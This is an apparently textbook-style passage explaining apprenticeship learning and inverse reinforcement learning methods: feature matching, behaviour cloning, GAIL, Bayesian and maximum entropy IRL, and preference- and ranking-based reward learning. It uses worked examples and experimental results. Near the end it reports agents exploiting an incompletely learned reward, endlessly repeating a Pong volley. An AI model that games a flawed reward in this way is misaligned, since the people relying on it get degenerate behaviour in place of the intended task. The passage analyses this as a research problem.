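The main reason for asking a learner to return a policy is that people gain or lose by what an agent does, and a reward function matters to them only through the behaviour it leads to. A learned reward function also still has to be optimised, which can go wrong, as in the adversarial IRL maze. Abbeel and Ng proved that a learner can do well under the teacher's reward function without first identifying it. If it had to identify the reward first, this view would be much less appealing. They call learning a task by watching an expert *apprenticeship learning*.

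### Matching the teacher's totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the latent reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each state s has k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and R*(s) = w*·φ(s). The learner knows the features but not the weights w*, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the average discounted totals of the features over a run:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

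Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of π is w*·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever w* is.

The courier's totals, in minutes and crossings, are (3, 0) for the path and (1, 1) for the lawn. Suppose the teacher carelessly crosses the lawn on one trip in ten, so that the teacher's totals average (2.8, 0.1). Any policy with these average totals has a return of −2.8 − 5 × 0.1 = −3.3, the same as the teacher's.

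Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Estimate the teacher's feature expectations μ_E by averaging the totals in the demonstrations. Pick any policy to start a collection, and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the teacher beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin t. This is the *max-margin step*.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
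4. Otherwise, use w·φ as the reward, compute an optimal policy for it by reinforcement learning, add that policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

The max-margin step is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the two groups are the teacher's totals and those of the learned policies. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler *projection* version that needs no special solver and converged slightly faster in their tests.

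When the algorithm stops, the collection contains, for each possible w, at least one policy that performs within ε of the teacher. But nobody knows which w is right, and different weights may favour different policies. The designer can either choose a policy after inspecting at most k + 1 of them, or mix the policies. A mixed policy picks one member of the collection at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end, so its feature expectations are a weighted average of the members'. There is always some mixture whose feature expectations are within ε of μ_E.

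With the careless teacher, suppose the courier's collection starts with "always take the lawn". The teacher's totals differ from that policy's by (1.8, −0.9), so the max-margin step picks weights in the same direction, about +0.89 per minute and −0.45 per crossing. The best policy for those weights is to take the path. The teacher's totals lie on the line between the totals of these two policies, so no weights put the teacher ahead of both, and the algorithm stops. Taking the path on 90% of trips and the lawn on 10% matches the teacher exactly. The only reward function the algorithm used rewarded the courier for every minute of delay, which is the reverse of what the teacher wants.

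The general guarantee takes one line. If the final policy π̃ has feature expectations within ε of the teacher's, then

|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because a vector's length is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1 for w*. The argument works for every admissible w*, so the learner doesn't have to identify the true one. If the true reward isn't quite linear in the features, the extra loss is proportional to the largest error of the linear approximation in any state.

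Two theorems complete the case. The first is that the algorithm always stops, after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

The second concerns the number m of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy does within ε of the teacher if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

### What the bound asks for and what the experiments used

With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 12,000 × ln 600, or about 77,000 demonstrations. Returns can't exceed 10 in this case, so ε allows a loss of 5% of the maximum. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment also had 15 features, but it used only one two-minute demonstration for each driving style. The bound has to cover every environment and every teacher, so an ordinary task may need far less. The theorem shows that enough demonstrations will work, but the gap is too wide for it to explain why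 so few worked in the driving experiment.

On the 128 by 128 grids, which had 64 features, the algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than three simpler methods needed. One copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each block of the grid and never reached the expert's level because the expert's policy varied within blocks. The comparison counts only demonstrations, but Abbeel and Ng's method also had the exact transition probabilities and a program that solved the MDP, and the simpler methods used neither.

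In the driving simulator, one of the researchers drove in five styles on a highway with slower traffic. "Nice" avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. "Nasty" hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" leaves the road to avoid cars, and "right lane nasty" drives beside the road but comes back to hit them. "Middle lane" stays in its lane and ignores everyone. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers selected a policy by inspection:

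| Style | Share of time in collision, teacher | Share of time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.08 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.23 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.11 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.11 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.01 |

The match was looser on some other features. The nasty teacher spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent 32%. Because there was no written reward to score the learner against, the evidence is the similarity of these totals and the researchers' impression of the videos.

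The method reproduces whatever behavior it is shown. If the teacher really wants to hit cars, the resulting policy is aligned by definition, and MDP\R has no way to represent anyone else's objection. But the learner would produce the same crashes if the teacher had hit the cars through bad driving.

### Doing better than the teacher

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that Abbeel and Ng's apprentice does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". The careless teacher's courier will keep crossing the lawn on one trip in ten, even though the teacher's reward favours never crossing.

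Their remedy uses something designers often do know, which is whether each feature is good or bad. They define the features so that more is always better, for example by counting minutes saved instead of minutes spent. The weights are then all non-negative, and they add up to 1. The learner plays a game against an opponent. The learner picks a mixed policy ψ, and the opponent picks the weights that make ψ look worst compared with the teacher:

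v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

The value v* is never negative, because a policy that matches the teacher's totals scores zero whatever the opponent picks. It is positive when some policy beats the teacher on every feature.

To solve the game, Syed and Schapire's algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the teacher. It outputs an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's value is at least V(π_E) + v* − ε, where V(π_E) is the teacher's value. This is only a lower bound, so the learner may outperform the teacher.

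The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The bound on the number of demonstrations is also lower, though Syed and Schapire think the same analysis would apply to the older method. With the numbers used above, the bound falls from 77,000 to about 46,000 if the other approximation errors are zero. With 150 features, it falls from a million to about 63,000.

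In the garden, the sign assumption doesn't help with the careless teacher. Crossing less often takes more minutes, so the opponent can put all the weight on minutes, and v* is zero. Now suppose the teacher also wastes a minute at the gate on every trip. The teacher's totals are then 3.8 minutes and 0.1 crossings, and a courier that always takes the path without stopping does better on both. The algorithm finds this policy, which returns −3, compared with −4.3 for the teacher.

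Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a similar driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Teacher | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Teacher | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
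| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Teacher | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner with the destructive teacher has the same results as the learner with no teacher. Its improvement came from the signs, which are part of a hand-written reward function. The method would also have overruled Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, who wanted the collisions. So it gives the right answer only if the designer's signs are better evidence of what the teacher wants than the teacher's behaviour is. A designer who doubts a sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature makes v* zero and turns the method back into imitation.

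### Copying the actions

Both algorithms need the transition probabilities because they repeatedly compute optimal policies. *Behaviour cloning* doesn't need them, because it treats the demonstrations as a list of state-action pairs and trains a policy by supervised learning to give the teacher's actions high probability, usually by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the list. It is standard in robotics, where demonstrations capture skills that are hard to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, but warns that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in use. The robot may encounter states that the demonstrations don't cover.

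A cloned policy can suffer from *compounding errors*, where the loss grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a courier earns one point for each step it stays on the path, and its cloned policy steps off once in 10,000 steps on average. The teacher never left the path, so the data contain no example of getting back, and a courier that steps off loses all the remaining points. The average loss is about 0.5 points on a route of 100 steps and about 48 on a route of 1,000 steps, so a route ten times as long leads to a loss nearly a hundred times as large.

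A standard remedy is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, the learner runs its own policy, the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reached, and the learner retrains with these examples added. When the courier ended up on the grass, it would be told how to return. DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and can label situations they would never have got into themselves.

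Until recently, theory suggested that behaviour cloning needed a number of demonstrations that grew with the square of the task's length H. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this isn't always so. For a teacher who always takes the same action in a given state, minimising the logarithmic loss, as most practitioners already do, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

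regret compared with the teacher ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and Π is a finite set of policies that includes the teacher's. H doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 1,400 demonstrations limit the loss to 10% of R for a task of any length. On the courier's path, R equals H, so the bound grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

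Foster and colleagues prove this by comparing whole trajectories. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the teacher pass through the same states, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner can therefore reduce that chance using the teacher's data alone, and a disagreement lowers the total reward by at most R. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the teacher during training, such as DAgger, can improve on this guarantee. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the regret didn't grow with the length of the task.

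The result holds only if the set Π contains the teacher's policy and stays small as the task gets longer, which normally means that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the teacher's actions are partly random and every step carries reward, the quadratic growth can return.

Robots have a more basic problem, because their actions are continuous. A learner can come close to the teacher's steering angle but will almost never match it exactly, so an analysis that counts how often the two disagree doesn't apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed tasks in which a learner with a smooth, simple policy makes errors that grow at least as fast as 1.05ᴴ over H steps, up to a ceiling. After 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The errors grow even though the system itself damps out disturbances,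 because the learner can't tell which of two systems it is in, and behaviour that is stable in one is unstable in the other.

This lower bound applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning. It holds even if the learner knows the reward, so recovering the reward would not solve the problem. Knowing the dynamics would solve it, because the learner could then consider only policies that keep the system stable. In the formal problem, the learner has the transition probabilities, which Abbeel and Ng's method uses and behaviour cloning does not.

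Simchowitz and colleagues also show that more varied demonstrations or a more complex policy can avoid the exponential growth. One such policy is *action chunking*, where the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, report that nearly every large robot training effort of the past few years uses it. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the camera image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current image did. A policy that chose one action at a time from old images did as well as chunking. Human teachers evidently don't follow a policy in the usual sense, which requires choosing each action from the present state alone.

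A copied policy can also fail when the environment changes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies learners that halt partway through a task when that happens.

### Matching visits, or only matching success

Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL, 2016) combined imitation with practice in the environment. It trains a discriminator network to distinguish the teacher's state-action pairs from the learner's, and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy network to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. If training fully succeeds, the learner visits every state-action pair as often as the teacher does. Its return then equals the teacher's under *any* reward that depends on states and actions, because the return is the sum of each pair's reward times its discounted number of visits.

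GAIL extends Abbeel and Ng's idea by using a separate feature for every state-action pair. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the older algorithm as a similar game, between an imitator and someone who tries to distinguish it from the teacher with a linear classifier. GAIL's discriminator supplies the training signal but doesn't end up as a usable reward function, because it rates every pair the same once the policy matches the teacher's perfectly. Later methods such as DemoDICE and ReCOIL match visits using recorded data.

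Matching every visit copies far more of the teacher's behaviour than success requires. A maths question may have millions of correct written solutions, and a student needs only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study tasks where the learner gives one answer to each question, and they argue that supervised fine-tuning of language models is such a task. They assume that the latent reward belongs to a known finite set, but assume nothing about how the teacher chooses among correct answers. A learner can then match the teacher's success even where copying the teacher is impossible. For instance, if every answer is correct, any policy gets full marks, but no amount of data reveals one teacher's habits on infinitely many questions.

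Maximum likelihood, the principle behind behaviour cloning, can fail in this setting. Suppose each question has two answers, 0 and 1, and the learner considers two reward functions, the first of which counts only 0 as correct and the second of which counts both. The teacher always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others fits the data perfectly and is consistent with the second reward function. If the first reward function is the true one, the policy gets every new question wrong.

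Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses reward functions throughout but doesn't have to settle on one. It starts by giving each candidate reward function a weight of 1. The learner answers each question with the answer that has the most total weight, then sees the teacher's answer. Candidates that count the teacher's answer as wrong lose all their weight, and those that accept the teacher's answer but reject the learner's have their weight doubled. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the teacher's. But the true reward function's weight doubles with every mistake, so the number of mistakes is at most log₂ of the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, even though it is never told when it has made one. A majority vote among the candidates that fit the data can make more than 500.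 Joshi and colleagues note that their method resembles Syed and Schapire's.

### Adding judgements to demonstrations

Syed and Schapire relied on a designer's knowledge to correct a bad teacher. A person can instead mark which parts of the demonstrations are good or bad. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee add such marks to imitation learning without turning them into a reward. If an evaluator marks an action as bad, the method builds a target policy by dividing that action's probability by ten and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. If there are two actions, each with a probability of 50%, the marked one drops to about 9%. If the evaluator marks an action as good, the method divides the probabilities of the alternatives by ten instead, then rescales. An extra term in the training loss pulls the policy towards this target.

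Poole and Lee tested this on a navigation task in which an agent had to reach a goal by a particular route. The data combined up to 50 good demonstrations with 50 poor ones that never reached the goal, and a human evaluator marked the poor ones. They measured misalignment as the share of steps on which the agent touched a hidden hazard off the route. Adding the feedback to ReCOIL cut misalignment by up to 92% on a route through the middle and up to 67% on a route along the edge. Few of the poor demonstrations went near the edge, so marking them gave the learner little information about that area.

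The largest reduction, 98%, came from a simulated swimmer that had to stay below a speed limit. A program generated the negative feedback from the same speed violations that the researchers used to score the result, so the experiment shows the effect of near-perfect feedback rather than what a person would achieve. The navigation results are better evidence, though they rest on a small amount of human data and depend on how much of it the evaluator marks. With feedback on only 20% of the poor demonstrations, performance was barely better than with none.

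Poole and Lee also tried the same marks as a reward for an offline reinforcement learning method. On both routes, this gave lower success and more misalignment than using the marks to correct the policy directly.

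## The view that the output should be a reward function

A courier trained to take the path will keep taking it when roadworks make the lawn the better route, because its policy contains the teacher's choice but not the reasons for it. A courier with the teacher's reward function could work out that it should switch. Ng and Russell had this advantage in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes this phrase in its introduction to IRL.

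A reward function can be succinct even for a large road network. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment. Their reward function uses only 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, and the same weights apply whatever the destination. A policy would need a choice at every segment and a new set of choices for every destination. People can also read the weights and change any they think are wrong. Converted into seconds, the weights include a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

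Some researchers want the reward function for its own sake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of labour economists who study what workers value in a job offer and health economists who study how doctors trade risks against benefits.

Knowing the reward function could also let an agent outperform its teacher. An agent that knows what a clumsy teacher was trying to do can look for a better way to do it, whereas one that has only the teacher's actions can't tell which parts were intended and which were clumsy.

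These advantages depend on the learned reward being right in situations the teacher never demonstrated. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats the case for rewards almost word for word, but lists as an open question how well a learned reward works when the learner's transition probabilities differ from the teacher's.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

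Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the teacher's whole policy and the policy is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation. The reward is a vector r with one number for each state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the teacher's policy, and let Pₐ be the matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. The vector v, which holds the value of the teacher's policy from each state, then satisfies

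v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action leads, on average, to better next states. This means that Pv must be at least as large as Pₐv in every state. Substituting for v gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

Everything here except r is known, so each alternative action in each state contributes one linear inequality.

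In the courier's case, rewards that belong to states need a separate state for the damage. Suppose the courier can arrive at the door in the ordinary way, with a reward of 0, or across the grass, with a reward of r_L. The two points along the path have rewards r₁ and r₂, and γ = 0.9. The only real choice is at the gate, so there is one inequality:

r₁ + 0.9 r₂ ≥ r_L

The teacher's rewards satisfy the inequality, since −1.9 is greater than −5, but so does a reward of zero in every state. In any MDP with rewards of this kind, giving every state the same reward satisfies all the inequalities, because every policy then has the same return.

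Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. The first favours rewards that make the teacher's action much better than the next best one, and the second favours rewards that are zero in most states. The learner chooses r to maximise

Σ (value of the teacher's action − value of the best alternative) − λ Σ |r(s)|

where both sums run over the states. The solution must satisfy the inequalities, and no reward may exceed a limit r_max in size. Without the limit, doubling every reward would double the margin indefinitely. The whole problem is a *linear programme*, meaning that it can be written with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves such problems quickly and without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

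For the courier, the quantity to maximise is r₁ + 0.9r₂ − r_L − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r_L|). With λ = 0.5, the solution sets r₁ and r₂ to +r_max and r_L to −r_max. With λ = 0.95, r₂ falls to zero. Once λ exceeds 1, the penalty outweighs any margin and every reward is zero. Both non-zero solutions give the courier positive reward for being on the path, although the teacher dislikes every minute of the walk. The tie-breaking rules eliminate useless answers, but they reflect a designer's taste in reward functions and add no evidence about the teacher.

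*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses a different rule, picking the reward that maximises the gap between the teacher and a policy that is probably bad, such as one that acts at random. But no rule can create a gap in every case. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats each inequality as a point in space and a reward function as a plane through the origin that keeps all the points on one side. If every such plane passes through at least one point, no reward function makes the teacher's policy strictly better than every alternative.

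Zhu and colleagues tested Ng and Russell's programme on a 16 by 16 grid where 10% of moves were random. Given the teacher's complete optimal policy, the programme took 1.65 seconds to find a reward whose cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85 (1 would mean the same direction). The optimal policy for this reward agreed with the teacher's in 94% of states. The programme's constraints make the teacher's policy optimal under the recovered reward too, so in the other 6% of states there are presumably ties between actions. A reward that was aligned in the sense defined earlier would have broken these ties correctly.

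Real teachers are harder to learn from. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a snake chases a reward that moves to a random cell each time the snake reaches it. Over a whole run, the snake takes conflicting actions in the same cell, and the original program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They therefore cut the record into pieces, one for each goal, and solve each piece separately. In this example, they gave the program the times at which the goal moved.

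### Bayesian IRL and its two losses

Ramachandran and Amir keep every candidate reward and give each one a probability. They assume that the teacher is trying to maximise the reward, with a policy that stays the same over time. A teacher who is still exploring, or who changes route after a complaint about the lawn, violates these assumptions. The chance of seeing action a in state s is then

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a, R))

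where Q* is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. This is the noisy-choice model applied to one action at a time. Because the policy doesn't change, the learner can multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions, and Bayes' rule turns the product into a posterior distribution over rewards.

The prior distribution can reflect the kind of task. A uniform prior suits a designer with no expectations. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits tasks where few states matter, and a Beta prior suits tasks with a few valuable goals and many states of low reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the teacher's policy is optimal and fully known, the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. Using the penalty λ in that algorithm is therefore equivalent to assuming that most rewards are close to zero.

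The posterior is used for two tasks, each with its own measure of error. In reward learning, the aim is an estimate R̂ close to the true reward R. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. In apprenticeship learning, the loss is the regret of the learned policy, V*(R) − V(π, R), combined over all starting states.

Suppose the courier's learner knows that a = 1 and believes that b is 1 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3. The two tasks then favour different estimates:

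| Estimate of b | Expected absolute error | Route it favours | Expected regret of that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 1 | 2.4 | Lawn | 2.1 |
| Mean, 3.4 | 3.36 | Path | 0.7 |

The median is closer to the truth on average but leads to three times as much regret. If b is really 1, the teacher loses only 1 by taking the path, but if b is really 9, the teacher loses 7 by crossing the lawn. The mean gives the possibility that b is 9 enough weight to change the route.

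Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning on the mean reward is the right approach in general. For a fixed policy π, the value from a state s is the expected discounted number of visits to each state, multiplied by that state's reward and added up. If the vector w(s, π) holds the visits, then

V(π, s, R) = w(s, π) · R

and so E[V(π, s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π under the mean reward. The other part of the regret, V*(s, R), doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so minimising expected regret means maximising value under the mean reward. An optimal policy for the mean reward does this from every state. The learner can therefore solve one ordinary MDP instead of evaluating every policy under every candidate reward.

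Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of ways to combine the states' regrets, but their proof works only when the regrets are added. If the loss is the regret in the worst state, it also matters whether mistakes in different states occur under the same candidate reward, which can't be determined from the mean reward. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment and no further evidence about the reward. If the courier could ask the teacher about the lawn before setting off, planning with the mean reward would not account for the value of asking.

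Calculating the posterior mean exactly is usually impractical, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, their PolicyWalk algorithm proposes a small change to the reward. It always accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and sometimes accepts it if the new reward is less probable. It also stores the current optimal policy and computes a new one only when the old one stops being optimal, which avoids most of the planning.

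In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the method had much lower error than Ng and Russell's algorithm in both the reward and the resulting policy. Both simulated teachers were imperfect, since one had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimum and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The comparison therefore favours a method that allows for mistakes over one that assumes none. In a separate test on adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states reduced the error further.

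### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues started from the feature matching in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Many mixtures of policies can match an imperfect teacher's totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the totals and otherwise has the highest *entropy*, meaning that it is as spread out as the constraint allows. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

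P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a trajectory, f(ζ) holds its feature totals, θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

To fit θ, the learner maximises the log-probability of the demonstrations. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is

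(the teacher's average feature totals) − (the model's expected feature totals)

If the teacher's total for a feature is higher than the model's expected total, the learner raises that feature's weight. At the optimum the two sets of totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also covers an agent that follows the fitted distribution. When outcomes are certain, every local optimum is also a global optimum. The algorithm computes the expected totals by passing backwards and then forwards through the states, so it doesn't have to list every trajectory.

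The careless teacher, who crosses the lawn on one trip in ten, averages 2.8 minutes and 0.1 crossings. With both weights at zero, the model takes each route half the time and averages 2 minutes and 0.5 crossings. The gradient is the teacher's averages minus the model's, or (0.8, −0.4). Following the gradient until it reaches zero gives weights of about +0.88 per minute and −0.44 per crossing, and the model then also crosses on one trip in ten.

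A reward of −1 per minute and −4.2 per crossing fits the demonstrations equally well. The path is strictly better under either reward, so a courier that optimises the learned reward never crosses the lawn and outperforms its teacher, whereas one that follows the fitted distribution reproduces the teacher's lapses. The improvement depends on the lapses being rarer than the good choices. If the teacher absent-mindedly crossed on nine trips in ten, the same method would learn that the teacher prefers the lawn.

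The model assumes that a teacher's mistake is exponentially less likely the more reward it loses, and that only a trajectory's total reward affects its probability. The reward also has to be linear in features the designer chose. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on the teacher's behaviour.

They also object to Ramachandran and Amir's choice model. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. In the action-by-action model, the best policy may not be the most probable, so a learner can mistake the layout of the roads for a preference.

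Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points:

| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
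| Noisy choice at each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The advantage over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. The drivers' latent rewards are unknown, so the test measures how well each method predicts what drivers do rather than how accurate the learned weights are.

Later versions of maximum entropy IRL build the randomness into the teacher's objective. In the version Kang describes, the teacher maximises the return plus a bonus for the entropy of each choice, which leads to

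Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)]

with each action's probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). In the example of the three routes, the logarithm adds log 2 to the value of the road that leads to two of them, and all three routes again get a probability of one third.

Kang proves that this model is equivalent to one economists have used for decades, called *dynamic discrete choice*. In the economists' version, the teacher makes no mistakes. Each option has an extra benefit or drawback at that moment, which the teacher can see and the researcher can't. With suitable scaling, the two models predict the same behaviour, so they can't be distinguished by recorded choices, however many there are. But they have different implications for the courier. The teacher who crosses the lawn on one trip in ten may be careless, or may be in a hurry that day. A courier that can't see the reason should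 take the path in both cases. One that could find out about the hurry should sometimes cross, but only if the economists' version is true.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Demonstrations require a teacher who can do the task, and nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Three processes ran at the same time:

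1. The agent practised and used reinforcement learning to increase its predicted reward.
2. The program selected pairs of clips from this practice, and a person said which was better, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. A neural network learned to predict the reward at each step, so that the clip with the higher total was more likely to be the one the person preferred.

The third process used the noisy-choice formula but added a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people sometimes misjudge even an obvious pair.

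Earlier researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with large neural networks and little human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward, agents did slightly better than those given the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that learning was easier because agents trained on the learned reward got credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

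The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The robotics results with human feedback also come from a single run per task.

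The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and the evidence of success is a video, because no reward function for backflips existed to score the agent. The case for learning a reward first is partly economic. Practice needs an evaluation at every step, but people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Five hours of comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day's computing. However, a neural network reward lacks one of the advantages claimed for rewards, because nobody can read it the way Ziebart and colleagues read their road costs.

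### Doing better than every demonstration

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argue that ordinary IRL is limited by the teacher's performance because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. The same is true of maximum entropy IRL, which allows for occasional mistakes but still looks for a reward that justifies what the teacher mostly did. Their method instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

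For example, suppose a teacher who dawdles shows the courier three walks. The first follows the path and takes 6 minutes, the second follows the path and takes 8, and the third crosses the lawn and takes 5. The teacher ranks them in that order, from best to worst. If the reward is −a′ per minute and −b′ per crossing, preferring the first walk to the second implies that a′ is positive, and preferring the second to the third implies that b′ is greater than 3a′. Under every reward that fits the ranking, the best walk is therefore to follow the path without stopping, which takes 3 minutes and which the teacher never showed. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, because that would make the three walks equal. The ranking thus provides the information about which features are good that Syed and Schapire's learner needed from a designer.

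The method, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), trains a neural network reward function on such rankings and then trains a policy to maximize that reward. It cuts the demonstrations into short pieces, each of which inherits the rank of its demonstration. Some of these inherited ranks are wrong, since a bad run can contain a good stretch, but the cutting produces many more comparisons. In the experiments with simulated robots, as few as nine demonstrations provided 5,000 training pairs. Unlike Christiano and colleagues' method, T-REX needs no human input once the policy starts training.

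Across Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting agents often more than doubled the score of the best demonstration. T-REX tolerated substantial noise in the rankings. It also worked when the runs were ranked only by the order in which a learner produced them while improving with practice.

The robot experiments tested T-REX under favourable conditions. The demonstrations came from an agent at successive stages of training on the true reward, and were ranked by their true returns. The tasks were to move forward as fast as possible without falling, so the same qualities that made a mediocre run better than a bad one also made a good run better than a mediocre one. A harder test would be a task in which increasing something helps at first but eventually does harm. For example, if the demonstrator always drove below the speed limit and the teacher ranked faster runs higher, the ranking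 would contain no evidence of the limit.

### The reward and the policy trained on it

The main objection to returning a reward function is that it is only as good as the policy someone later trains on it, as the adversarial IRL maze showed. Optimising the reward changes the agent's behaviour, and the new policy can reach states where nobody has checked the reward.

Christiano and colleagues found the same problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward network had learned only part of the game from the early clips. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains, so that the reward is corrected as the policy's behavior changes.

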